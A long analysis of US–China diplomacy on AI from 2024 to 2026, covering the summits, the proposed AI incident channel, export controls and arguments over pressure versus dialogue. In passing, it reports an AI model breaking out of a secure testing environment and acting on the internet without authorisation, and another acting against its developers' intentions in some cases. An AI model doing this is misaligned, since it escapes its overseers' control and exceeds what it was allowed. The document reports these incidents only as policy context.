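The idea for the Lima nuclear agreement probably did not originate at the May dialogue in Geneva, although Concordia AI's newsletter describes the agreement as a product of that meeting. If the negotiation took more than a year, as Sullivan's dates indicate, it began by the time of the Woodside summit, six months before the Geneva meeting. The meeting may still have helped advance the text. Kimmel mentions that the two governments set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, which would be better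 evidence that officials with a narrow subject can make progress, but he does not describe what it did.

The mismatch in Geneva weakens the case for both leaders' summits and separate technical talks. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks without deciding whether to discuss the dangers of advanced AI or cooperation in general, and their officials did not resolve this in six months of preparation. Clearer instructions from the two presidents might have led China to send a better delegation, but Beijing may not have been ready to discuss extreme risks with anyone. Singer describes the conversation he wanted in 2026 as "previously impossible", because in 2024 only the Americans took those risks seriously enough.

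A less charitable reading is that both governments mainly wanted other countries to see them talking. Karman Lucero argued along these lines in Project Syndicate in August 2024, writing that Geneva had shown the two governments would keep giving lip service to dialogue despite their rivalry. The published accounts are consistent with this, since each government repeated its existing position on global rules and added a complaint about the other. A year of work on the Lima sentence is harder to explain that way, because Beijing could have looked responsible with less effort by signing the text in Seoul.

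### The lapse and the unofficial talks

RSIS warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the official talks, and none took place in the administration's first year. According to Geopolitechs, the two governments' AI negotiations were mostly about chips and computing power until the Beijing summit in May 2026.

Unofficial talks continued throughout. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. One of the oldest, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, deals with AI and national security and has run for about seven years. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than trust, since both governments recognise that AI could accidentally escalate a conflict.

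This record gives some support to the claim that specialist talks last longer than political ones. But scholars can keep talking partly because they cannot commit anyone to anything, so a government gains less by cancelling their meetings than by cancelling official ones. Sullivan wants Track II talks to continue, but he thinks there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments.

Participants in the two kinds of talks also have different ideas of what is achievable. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in Track II work or AI safety, to rate twelve possible subjects for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The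 Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. Thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's contacts, are too few to measure opinion in either group. The former officials may also have been judging the prospects for AI talks by years of frustrating talks on other subjects.

When Kimmel combined the ratings for value and feasibility, the top subjects included AI's possible help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the misuse of AI by non-state groups. Specialists can discuss these risks in technical terms, and neither government wants non-state groups to have such weapons.

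The unofficial experts also lobbied for the official channel to reopen. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for government talks on AI to resume. The following month Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

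## What the 2026 Trump–Xi summits did about AI

In May 2026, three months after Fu Ying's appeal in Munich, the two presidents agreed to hold official talks on AI. In between, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it to the developer for repair or use it to break into computers running the software. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations rather than the public.

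Banks, hospitals and power companies in both countries rely on much of the same software, so both governments had reason to worry. Scott Bessent described the American concern on CNBC during the Beijing summit. According to the transcript Geopolitechs published, he called the AI model Mythos a "step function jump" and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He wanted a protocol with China to keep such models away from non-state actors.

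Chinese institutions could not examine Mythos, which gave them another reason for concern. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited Mythos as evidence that AI was advancing quickly and that managing its risks had become a global problem, aisafetychina reported.

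Mythos probably changed more minds in Washington than in Beijing, because Chinese scholars and former officials were already asking for talks, while the Trump administration had shown little interest for over a year. But the model also gave Trump something to boast about, and on Fox News after the Beijing summit he said several times that the United States was leading China "by a lot".

### Beijing, May

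Beijing was the first to formally announce the AI dialogue. The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed the dialogue two days later, and Geopolitechs noted that the White House had still not formally announced it. Americans had heard about it only from interviews with Trump and Bessent.

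Trump gave an ambiguous answer when Fox News asked whether the two countries would agree on guardrails. He said he and Xi had talked about it, but that it was hard to say "Let's put on guardrails" when they were competing with each other. A few sentences later he said, "we want to have some guardrails." An official preparing for the talks could have used this answer to support either a cautious or an ambitious American position.

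Bessent was more definite, saying the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen weeks.

The Chinese announcement did not specify what the dialogue would cover. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which suggested a wider agenda than Bessent's. Chinese scholars had more detailed ideas, according to a summary by aisafetychina. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She proposed exchanges on how to test models, exercises based on hypothetical accidents, and a way to notify each other of real ones. She also warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

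Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted similar exchanges but set conditions. She wrote that China would not accept a subordinate place in a risk assessment system designed by the United States, and that neither country should use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Her second condition conflicts with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful AI away from non-state actors, because anyone can download an open-source model. The two governments could discuss this problem, but they would have trouble agreeing on a solution while Chinese companies publish their best models and American companies mostly do not.

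The presidents therefore delegated almost everything. They had agreed that their governments should talk about AI, but neither government had published an agenda or named the participants. Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less certain about what the new channels would achieve.

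### Washington, September

By September, people were worrying less about criminals using AI and more about AI systems acting on their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had announced a precautionary slowdown in development, and Sam Altman had slowed OpenAI's work too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the week of the summit, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of a secure testing environment and acted on the internet without authorisation. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the presidents' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

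Chinese state media and commentators had another explanation for the American interest in talks, Asia Times (2026) reported: the Trump administration feared losing its lead in AI, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. Those partnerships may have added to the pressure on Washington, but Bessent had been promoting the talks since May.

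The first official exchange on AI since 2024 took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the officials kept export controls on chips out of the discussion and that Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal. The two sides agreed to keep talking, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

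Little else about the exchange is public. Xinhua gave AI one sentence at the end of its report on the trade talks and did not mention the American proposal. After the Geneva talks, by contrast, both governments published accounts of what they had discussed.

The presidents sounded further apart than their officials when they met on 24 September. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", The Business Times reported. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also."

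The contrast was partly in tone. Xi did not publicly propose any limit on AI, and a promise to keep it under human control is compatible with building ever more powerful models. *Xi-Trump Talks* (Pandey, 2026) reports that he also told Trump the two countries should use each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, probably referring to American export controls. Xi could therefore advocate safety and criticize American policy without burdening Chinese companies. But Trump exaggerated when he attributed his own position to China, because Xi had at least called for joint efforts to prevent misuse of AI.

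The two countries' written versions of the results were almost identical, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. The versions that ChinaTechNews reproduced differ slightly. The White House described the dialogue as already established and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council said the two sides had agreed to establish the dialogue and that the exchange would take place "in November 2026".

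The White House also claimed that the two countries had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence". The Chinese text, published a day later, used "artificial intelligence" throughout its passage on the subject. The disagreement was trivial, but it showed that an American claim about what China had accepted could differ from China's own account.

Neither text mentioned keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, the aim Bessent had emphasised in May. The incident channel suited the newer concern about AI systems that act on their own, and it avoided the dispute over open-source models. It may also have been easier to announce because the governments had not decided how it would work. On 3 October, a week after both governments had announced an agreement to create the channel, Axios still headlined an interview with Bessent *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system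 with China* (Brown, 2026). The two governments had so far reached only the kind of agreement in principle that George Marshall complained about.

### The Treasury's lead

The September texts do not name anyone to run the dialogue, but the Treasury has led it for the United States. Bessent proposed the notification mechanism and described the dialogue's subjects in a November speech. For China, He Lifeng led the September talks, although Beijing had reportedly suggested Vice Finance Minister Liao Min as Bessent's contact.

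The only participants Xinhua named in New York were Bessent, He and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. AI specialists may have accompanied them, but the published reports do not mention any. The presidents raised AI, economic ministers negotiated a few sentences about it, and the two governments published those sentences. The events of 2026 are poor evidence about technical channels because the governments have not visibly used one.

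The arrangement has some advantages. Bessent can speak to Trump directly, and he already met regularly with He Lifeng about trade, so the two governments could discuss AI without first setting up a new body. Arranging the Geneva meeting had taken six months, even with both presidents' approval.

But Bessent cannot speak for the whole administration. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026), Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy there, was surprised that Trump and Michael Kratsios, then the White House science adviser, took such a hard line at the United Nations after Bessent had sounded more open to AI safety. A Chinese official who heard both messages that week would have had to guess which was American policy. Bessent also does not control chip policy, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

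### Shenzhen, November

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. The two countries would also share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. The Shenzhen meeting was supposed to advance this work.

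Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, trade and American farmers, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). He later said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account contained only the familiar wish to keep AI under human control.

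Trump had moved some way from his September remark about leaving AI exactly where it was. He also rejected global regulation on the day he met Xi, but this is consistent with his mention of guardrails, since a president can oppose rules made by a large international body and still accept a few with one rival. Nobody has described the guardrails, so Trump could have meant limits on AI, the incident channel or something else.

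The next day, Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Without a text, even the scope of the promise is unclear. Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version would cover a warship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles, but the last would not if a person had ordered the ship's operation.

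There are reasons to believe Bessent's account. He had just returned from the meeting, Xi had publicly called for human control of AI, and Biden and Xi had affirmed a similar principle about nuclear weapons in 2024. However, that 2024 statement was much narrower, and Jake Sullivan said it took more than a year to negotiate. It would be surprising if Beijing had accepted a rule for all major military operations in an hour's conversation that also covered trade and Iran. Officials could have prepared the agreement in secret, but then both governments would have had a text to publish. Perhaps one of the two men said that people should remain in charge, the other agreed, and Bessent later described this as a commitment.

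### Whether the November session took place

The governments had promised an AI exchange for November, but as of 5 December there was no public account of a separate session, so it is unclear whether one took place. Bessent said before Shenzhen that they had launched the dialogue, but this does not establish that they held a session. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and reported that public statements did not say who would staff the incident channel.

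The two governments may have counted the summit itself as the AI exchange, or officials may have met privately around it. A private meeting would not necessarily be a bad sign, since specialists can sometimes speak more freely without publicity. The trade talks were more public. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The AI exchange came out of the same series of summits as the board, but no first meeting has been announced.

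### Groundwork or ceremony

Analysts quoted in CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the working groups created there because they could keep disputes from escalating. Analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) said the AI channel could matter longer than the extension of the tariff truce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the agreement to continue the dialogue was significant and that other countries might copy the notification mechanism. Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology in California, wanted the two governments to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

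This is a reasonable case for a modest result. Officials who already know each other can probably interpret a warning faster than strangers can, and may be more willing to believe it. But a habit requires repeated meetings, and the two governments have publicly confirmed only one exchange on AI since Trump returned to office. The favourable judgements also date from September, before the November session.

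Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the AI dialogue "thinner than expected" on 25 September, before the White House published its text. He also considered it highly unusual that the summit had ended while officials were still negotiating its economic results. The trade talks were unfinished despite a large staff and months of preparation, so it is not surprising that AI received only a few sentences.

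Jeffrey Prescott's essay for the Carnegie Endowment, published five days after the summit, was the harshest assessment. He contrasted the state dinner, where the heads of AI companies "clinked glasses", with what those companies were disclosing about their products. Anthropic reported that its newest model was misaligned, acting against its developers' intentions, at least 1.5 percent of the time. OpenAI's agents had interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites, including the Census Bureau's. Companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Prescott wrote that the summit would be remembered as a "fatal blunder" if a more harmful incident happened before governments acted.

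He thought some understanding could reduce the risk, even if each country only took its own measures in parallel, and he did not demand a treaty. He also pointed out that the administration had restricted the release of Anthropic's Fable model that summer and then quickly lifted the restrictions, which he took as a sign that it had no consistent policy on AI safety.

Prescott was right that the summit achieved little on AI, and the channel's slow progress over the following two months supports him. It is harder to show that the presidents could have reached an agreement. Four days before they met, Beijing had not publicly accepted even a system for warnings, and Trump was reluctant to add guardrails. A longer meeting might not have produced anything more substantial.

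Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave a simpler explanation for the limited result. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both also regard AI as a way to compete, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Trump had made nearly the same point in May. Her explanation is consistent with the incident channel, which lets both countries keep developing AI as before.

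### Before Miami

Trump said in a Fox News interview that he expected to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). As early as July, sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington had thinned out the G20's agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting, as Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*.

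Trade is likely to take up much of the time in Miami, because the tariff cuts are still unsettled and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The September text set no date for AI talks after November, and neither government is known to have announced an AI agreement for the Miami meeting.

### The outcomes on the ladder

The table places each of the year's results on the ladder of outcomes described at the beginning, which runs from exchanges of information to verified limits.

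| Outcome | Where it stood on 5 December 2026 | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in Beijing to open a dialogue | China announced it, and American officials confirmed it in interviews | Below the first rung, since it only gave officials permission to talk |
| Exchange in New York | Took place on 20 September as part of trade talks | Exchange of information |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Both governments announced it in writing, but the November session is unconfirmed | Exchange of information |
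| Incident channel | Both governments agreed to it in writing, but there is no public sign that it works | Confidence-building measure, so far only promised |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump mentioned them without details | None |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent reported it, and no written statement contains it | None yet; parallel statements if both governments affirm it |

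If Trump and Xi each made their restraint conditional on the other's, the military item would be a politically binding commitment and could rank higher. Bessent's remark that "both sides agree" could mean they did so, or only that both presidents hold the same view. A sentence published by both governments would settle the question.

None of the three summits produced a published sentence on AI as specific as the one from Lima in 2024, where the US and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

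## Why US–China agreements on AI are hard in any format

Since 2023, presidents, ministers and diplomats have tried to get the United States and China to agree on something about AI, with modest results each time. Better-matched delegations and clearer terms would remove some of the obstacles, but the race for advantage, the dispute over chips and China's distrust of arms control would remain whoever negotiated.

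### The race and the size of the gap

In April 2026 Bessent told The Wall Street Journal, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," according to The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026). Xi has called AI "epoch-defining". Some Americans in the industry think the first self-improving model would give its owner an enormous strategic advantage, while Chinese experts tend to see AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

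Governments that think this way can still exchange testing methods, since this hardly affects the race. But a limit on training could take away the leader's advantage or the follower's chance to catch up. Specialists can look for measures that make AI safer without slowing either country much, but they can't change what their governments want. Kimmel adds that both governments may want talks that achieve nothing, since a dialogue fills out a summit statement, makes a country look responsible and delays binding rules.

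How much China would give up by accepting a limit depends partly on how far behind it is. McGuire put the gap at eight months before the Beijing summit in May. On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that models anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. These estimates measure different things, so they do not show that the gap shrank from eight months to three. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released.

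The gap in computing power is much wider. McGuire expected China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated on 6 November that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. McGuire thinks Chinese companies make up some of the difference by smuggling American chips, renting them through the cloud, and training models on the answers of better ones, which is called "distillation".

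China's lag of a few months in AI gives the United States little protection from dangerous models. Chinese companies publish most of their best models, so a model with an ability that an American company keeps from the public may be free to download within a year.

### McGuire's argument for pressure

McGuire led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, and before that he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He argues as follows:

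1. Both countries want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and in the long run they will have to cooperate to do it.
2. For now, Beijing worries more about falling further behind. While it thinks it can catch up, it will reject any limit that would stop it.
3. If it did accept a limit, it would probably cheat, because nobody could verify compliance and it would not fear reprisal.
4. Tighter export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own in return for modest limits on America's.
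5. Until then, the two governments should talk only about safety, and Washington should not expect an agreement.

McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months. If so, an eight-month lag would leave Chinese models a quarter as capable as American ones, and a 24-month lag would leave them a sixty-fourth as capable. This is why he calls two years "an eternity".

He rejects two other courses. The United States could let China catch up and hope that it kept its promises, but he sees this as a gamble on China's goodwill. Or the United States could wait for a disaster to change Beijing's priorities, which he sees as a gamble on a catastrophe.

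Good evidence supports the second step. People familiar with the Geneva talks told The Economist that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. American doubts about Beijing's sincerity also come from what Chinese companies publish. The documents released with DeepSeek's V4 model in April, for instance, omitted safeguards common at American companies.

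The fourth step is much weaker. At Glassboro in 1967, the Soviet Union was well behind in missiles and would not discuss limits. Talks opened only after it had largely caught up. Gerard Smith thought countries usually behave this way. Kimmel sees the same pattern in China's nuclear policy today, since Beijing appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind.

McGuire's best precedent is Safeguard, the American missile defence system, which helped persuade Moscow to accept the ABM Treaty. But Nixon could use Safeguard as leverage because he was willing to give most of it up. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks and offer only modest limits on American AI, so Beijing would be accepting a lasting disadvantage and getting little in return.

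He also needs to explain how the United States would catch cheating. He says no agreement with China could be verified today, yet he expects superior American models to make Beijing fear detection later. A better model might help American intelligence agencies break into Chinese networks or analyse satellite images, but it's not obvious that they could use it to find out what a data centre was training.

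The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but by McGuire's account the controls have not made Beijing willing to bargain. He blames loopholes, and he may be right, but no administration has tried controls as tight as those he wants, so his prediction about their effect is untested.

McGuire also predicted that nuclear weapons were "likely a class of one", the only military use of AI that both countries would agree to restrict. Six months later, Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in major military operations. If Beijing confirmed this, McGuire would be wrong. But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

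### Whether it took a missile crisis

McGuire writes that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Nine months later, the two countries had signed the hotline agreement and were about to sign the test ban. He argues that Chinese leaders have never had a comparable fright and so lack the sense of responsibility that the crisis gave American and Soviet leaders.

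The claim is nearly true of agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union alone. But in December 1959 both countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions and military bases on the continent and let each member inspect the others' stations. The ban was an easy concession because neither country planned to test there, though Moscow accepted the inspections at a time when it was resisting them on its own territory. The two governments also observed an informal moratorium on nuclear tests from late 1958 until 1961.

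More importantly, the negotiators of 1963 used work done before the crisis. The scientists in Geneva had concluded in 1958 that countries could detect tests in the air from a distance, and Eisenhower had first proposed to Khrushchev in April 1959 that they ban only atmospheric tests. The crisis helped make Khrushchev and Kennedy willing to sign a treaty that drew on five years of talks. An AI dialogue that produced no agreement could be useful in the same way. McGuire partly accepts this when he says that such a dialogue might lay a foundation for later negotiations.

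Chinese leaders have also faced a nuclear crisis. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear sites, and that October most of the Chinese leadership left Beijing for fear of an attack. The two governments opened talks about their border but did not agree to limit nuclear weapons. Xi was 16 at the time, so McGuire could fairly reply that today's leaders have never managed such a crisis, but the episode still suggests that fear alone does not lead to arms control.

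Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that governments have usually acted only after a tragic accident, such as the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal or the 1986 Chernobyl meltdown. Governments agreed on new safety standards after both accidents, a smaller step than limiting a rival's power.

### China's treaty record

McGuire describes China's record of keeping arms control commitments as poor but gives no examples. Beijing disagrees. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, lists the treaties China has joined, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral treaties, according to Asia News Network's *China releases white paper on arms control in new era*.

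The total makes China's record look slightly better than it is. China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has never ratified it. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) reports that American officials accuse China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in 2020, which China denies. However, China accepts international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not object to all outside checks.

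China has never accepted a numerical limit on its own nuclear forces. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) noted that the white paper does not commit China to restricting any particular weapons system. The white paper repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first but gives only a limited explanation of why the country is building so many more, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). China therefore has a fairly good record on treaties that apply to many countries and do not restrict its arsenal, but almost no record on the kind of agreement McGuire has in mind, in which it would accept limits on a capability it is trying to expand.

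### Why pressure may confirm Beijing's suspicions

Chinese strategists have written openly about their distrust, and *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) surveys a decade of their work. An authoritative 2013 military text called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. Many Chinese analysts thought the United States wanted to lock in its nuclear superiority and blame China if talks failed. They also noticed American withdrawals from treaties. A scholar writing in the Chinese army's newspaper found the US exit from the INF Treaty "entirely logical" because, in his view, Washington keeps only the treaties that serve its interests.

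In March 2026 a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, still said that China would not fall into America's arms control "trap". It called American "policy backsliding" the greatest risk to nuclear arms control, according to the translation in the newsletter *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired a month earlier.

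Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials wary of deals that could keep their country in second place. If Zhao is right, a larger American lead would make Chinese officials more wary of an agreement, which is the opposite of what McGuire expects.

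China's nuclear build-up gives some idea of how Beijing reacts to pressure. In 2020 Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, tried to bring China into talks by warning that the United States could "spend the adversary into oblivion". China did not join. In 2021 Hiim and Trøan cited an estimate that China had warheads numbering in the low 200s, and by January 2024 the estimate had reached about 500.

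Billingslea's warning did not cause that growth by itself. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, traces the first decision to expand to Xi's expectation of rising tension with Washington. As relations worsened, Xi became more convinced that the United States threatened China's political system, and the build-up accelerated. In Zhao's view, American weapons do not fully explain the build-up, because they had improved gradually. China also built large fields of fixed missile silos, although other options would have countered American missile defences more cheaply. Zhao concludes that Xi acted out of both insecurity and ambition, and thought a larger arsenal would make Washington treat China with more respect.

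A government that wants more power may keep building even if nobody threatens it, which complicates the case against McGuire. A gentler American policy would not necessarily make Xi accept limits on AI. But Zhao's evidence suggests that pressure would encourage China to build faster, at least for some years.

A different forum might reduce the distrust. Hiim and Trøan argue that Chinese leaders find it politically difficult to give in to Washington but harder to ignore an initiative from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Zhao makes a similar point in Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, though he thinks such pressure has weakened because all five are expanding their nuclear programmes. The one direct comparison on AI suggests the opposite. In 2024 China refused to sign the multilateral text in Seoul on AI and nuclear weapons, then agreed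 to much the same principle with Biden in Lima.

Handing the problem to specialists would have limited benefit. Shortly before foreign researchers discovered the new silos, senior Chinese nuclear experts were saying that China needed only modest improvements to its forces. Zhao reports that many still do not understand the military reasons for the build-up, and Xi has increasingly left such experts out of decisions. If AI policy works the same way, American specialists could reach an understanding with Chinese scientists who do not know what their leaders are planning. Zhao therefore recommends that the leaders discuss how the two countries should behave and that experts also conduct joint studies.

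### Export controls and "chips for safety"

Singer notes that in 2024 the United States refused to loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures. He, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want Washington to refuse again, although they hope for different things from the talks.

Sheehan's objection, that a government does safety work badly when it acts only as a favour, applies to any such bargain. China could also abandon a safety measure a month after receiving chips that would work for years and that the United States could not take back. According to Domino Theory, Anthropic argued in a memo published in May that a smaller gap between the two countries would itself make AI less safe, because their companies would feel more pressure to release models quickly and test them less. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and so has a commercial interest in the controls,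 but its reasoning does not depend on that interest.

The main dissenter is Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. He told The Wire China that export controls are "an act of aggression" and had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so the United States should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. But loosening controls that achieve little would be a small concession. Mallaby's case is stronger if Beijing resents the controls as an insult, because it might then agree to a pact to have them removed even if the chips themselves mattered less.

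Beijing's interest in such a trade is hard to judge. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Chinese regulators then blocked purchases. Chip controls were absent from the Beijing summit in May, partly because China saw them as less urgent as it moved towards making its own chips, MLex reported in *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026).

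Six months later China objected loudly to a new restriction. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese use of American chips in other countries. Data centres worldwide now need a US licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licences to buy advanced chips, because Washington thinks chips sold there are more likely to be diverted to China. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, Reuters reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

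China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the presidents, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This reaction is consistent with Beijing's coolness towards the H200, since Chinese officials may want domestic companies to buy Chinese chips at home while continuing to train models on American ones abroad.

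The rule closed one of the loopholes McGuire complains about, and Xi met Trump anyway. McGuire could take this as evidence that pressure and dialogue are compatible. But the Shenzhen meeting produced no published agreement on AI, so it shows only that Beijing was still willing to talk.

The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent was therefore running the AI dialogue with China while his department was drafting restrictions on China's AI. The administration was also divided over chip sales. Earlier that month, Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

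McGuire, Kimmel, and MacCarthy and Schonander all favour separate talks on chips and safety. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already discuss them. In 2026, however, the same economic officials also handled AI, so separating the talks would require different people as well as a different agenda. Even then, a Chinese delegation could do what one reportedly did in Geneva and refuse to discuss safety until it got an answer on chips.

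Hiim and Trøan's work suggests why excluding chips from AI talks may not succeed. They concluded that China would almost certainly reject an agreement limited to nuclear weapons, and that Washington might have to negotiate on missile defence because Chinese strategists care about it most. Chips have a similar place in the AI talks. An agenda without them is enough for exchanging testing methods, where China gives up nothing, but probably not for agreeing a limit on Chinese AI.

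### What "safety" and "controllable" mean

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". At the World AI Conference in July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American engineer might take "controllable" to mean that a model obeys its operators. In Chinese technology policy, however, the phrase has often meant technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Kimmel warns that such words can mean protecting users, or protecting a domestic industry and national security from foreign threats. If the two presidents signed a promise of controllable AI, one government could fulfill it by testing models and the other by replacing American chips.

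Nuclear diplomats have already had this problem with the term "strategic stability", where agreement among experts did not produce agreement between governments. To Western specialists, the term means that neither country can disarm the other with a first strike and neither feels pressure to build more weapons. Zhao writes that many Chinese nuclear experts accept that meaning, but that China's political leaders use the term for a generally stable relationship in which the United States accepts their political system and respects their "core interests".

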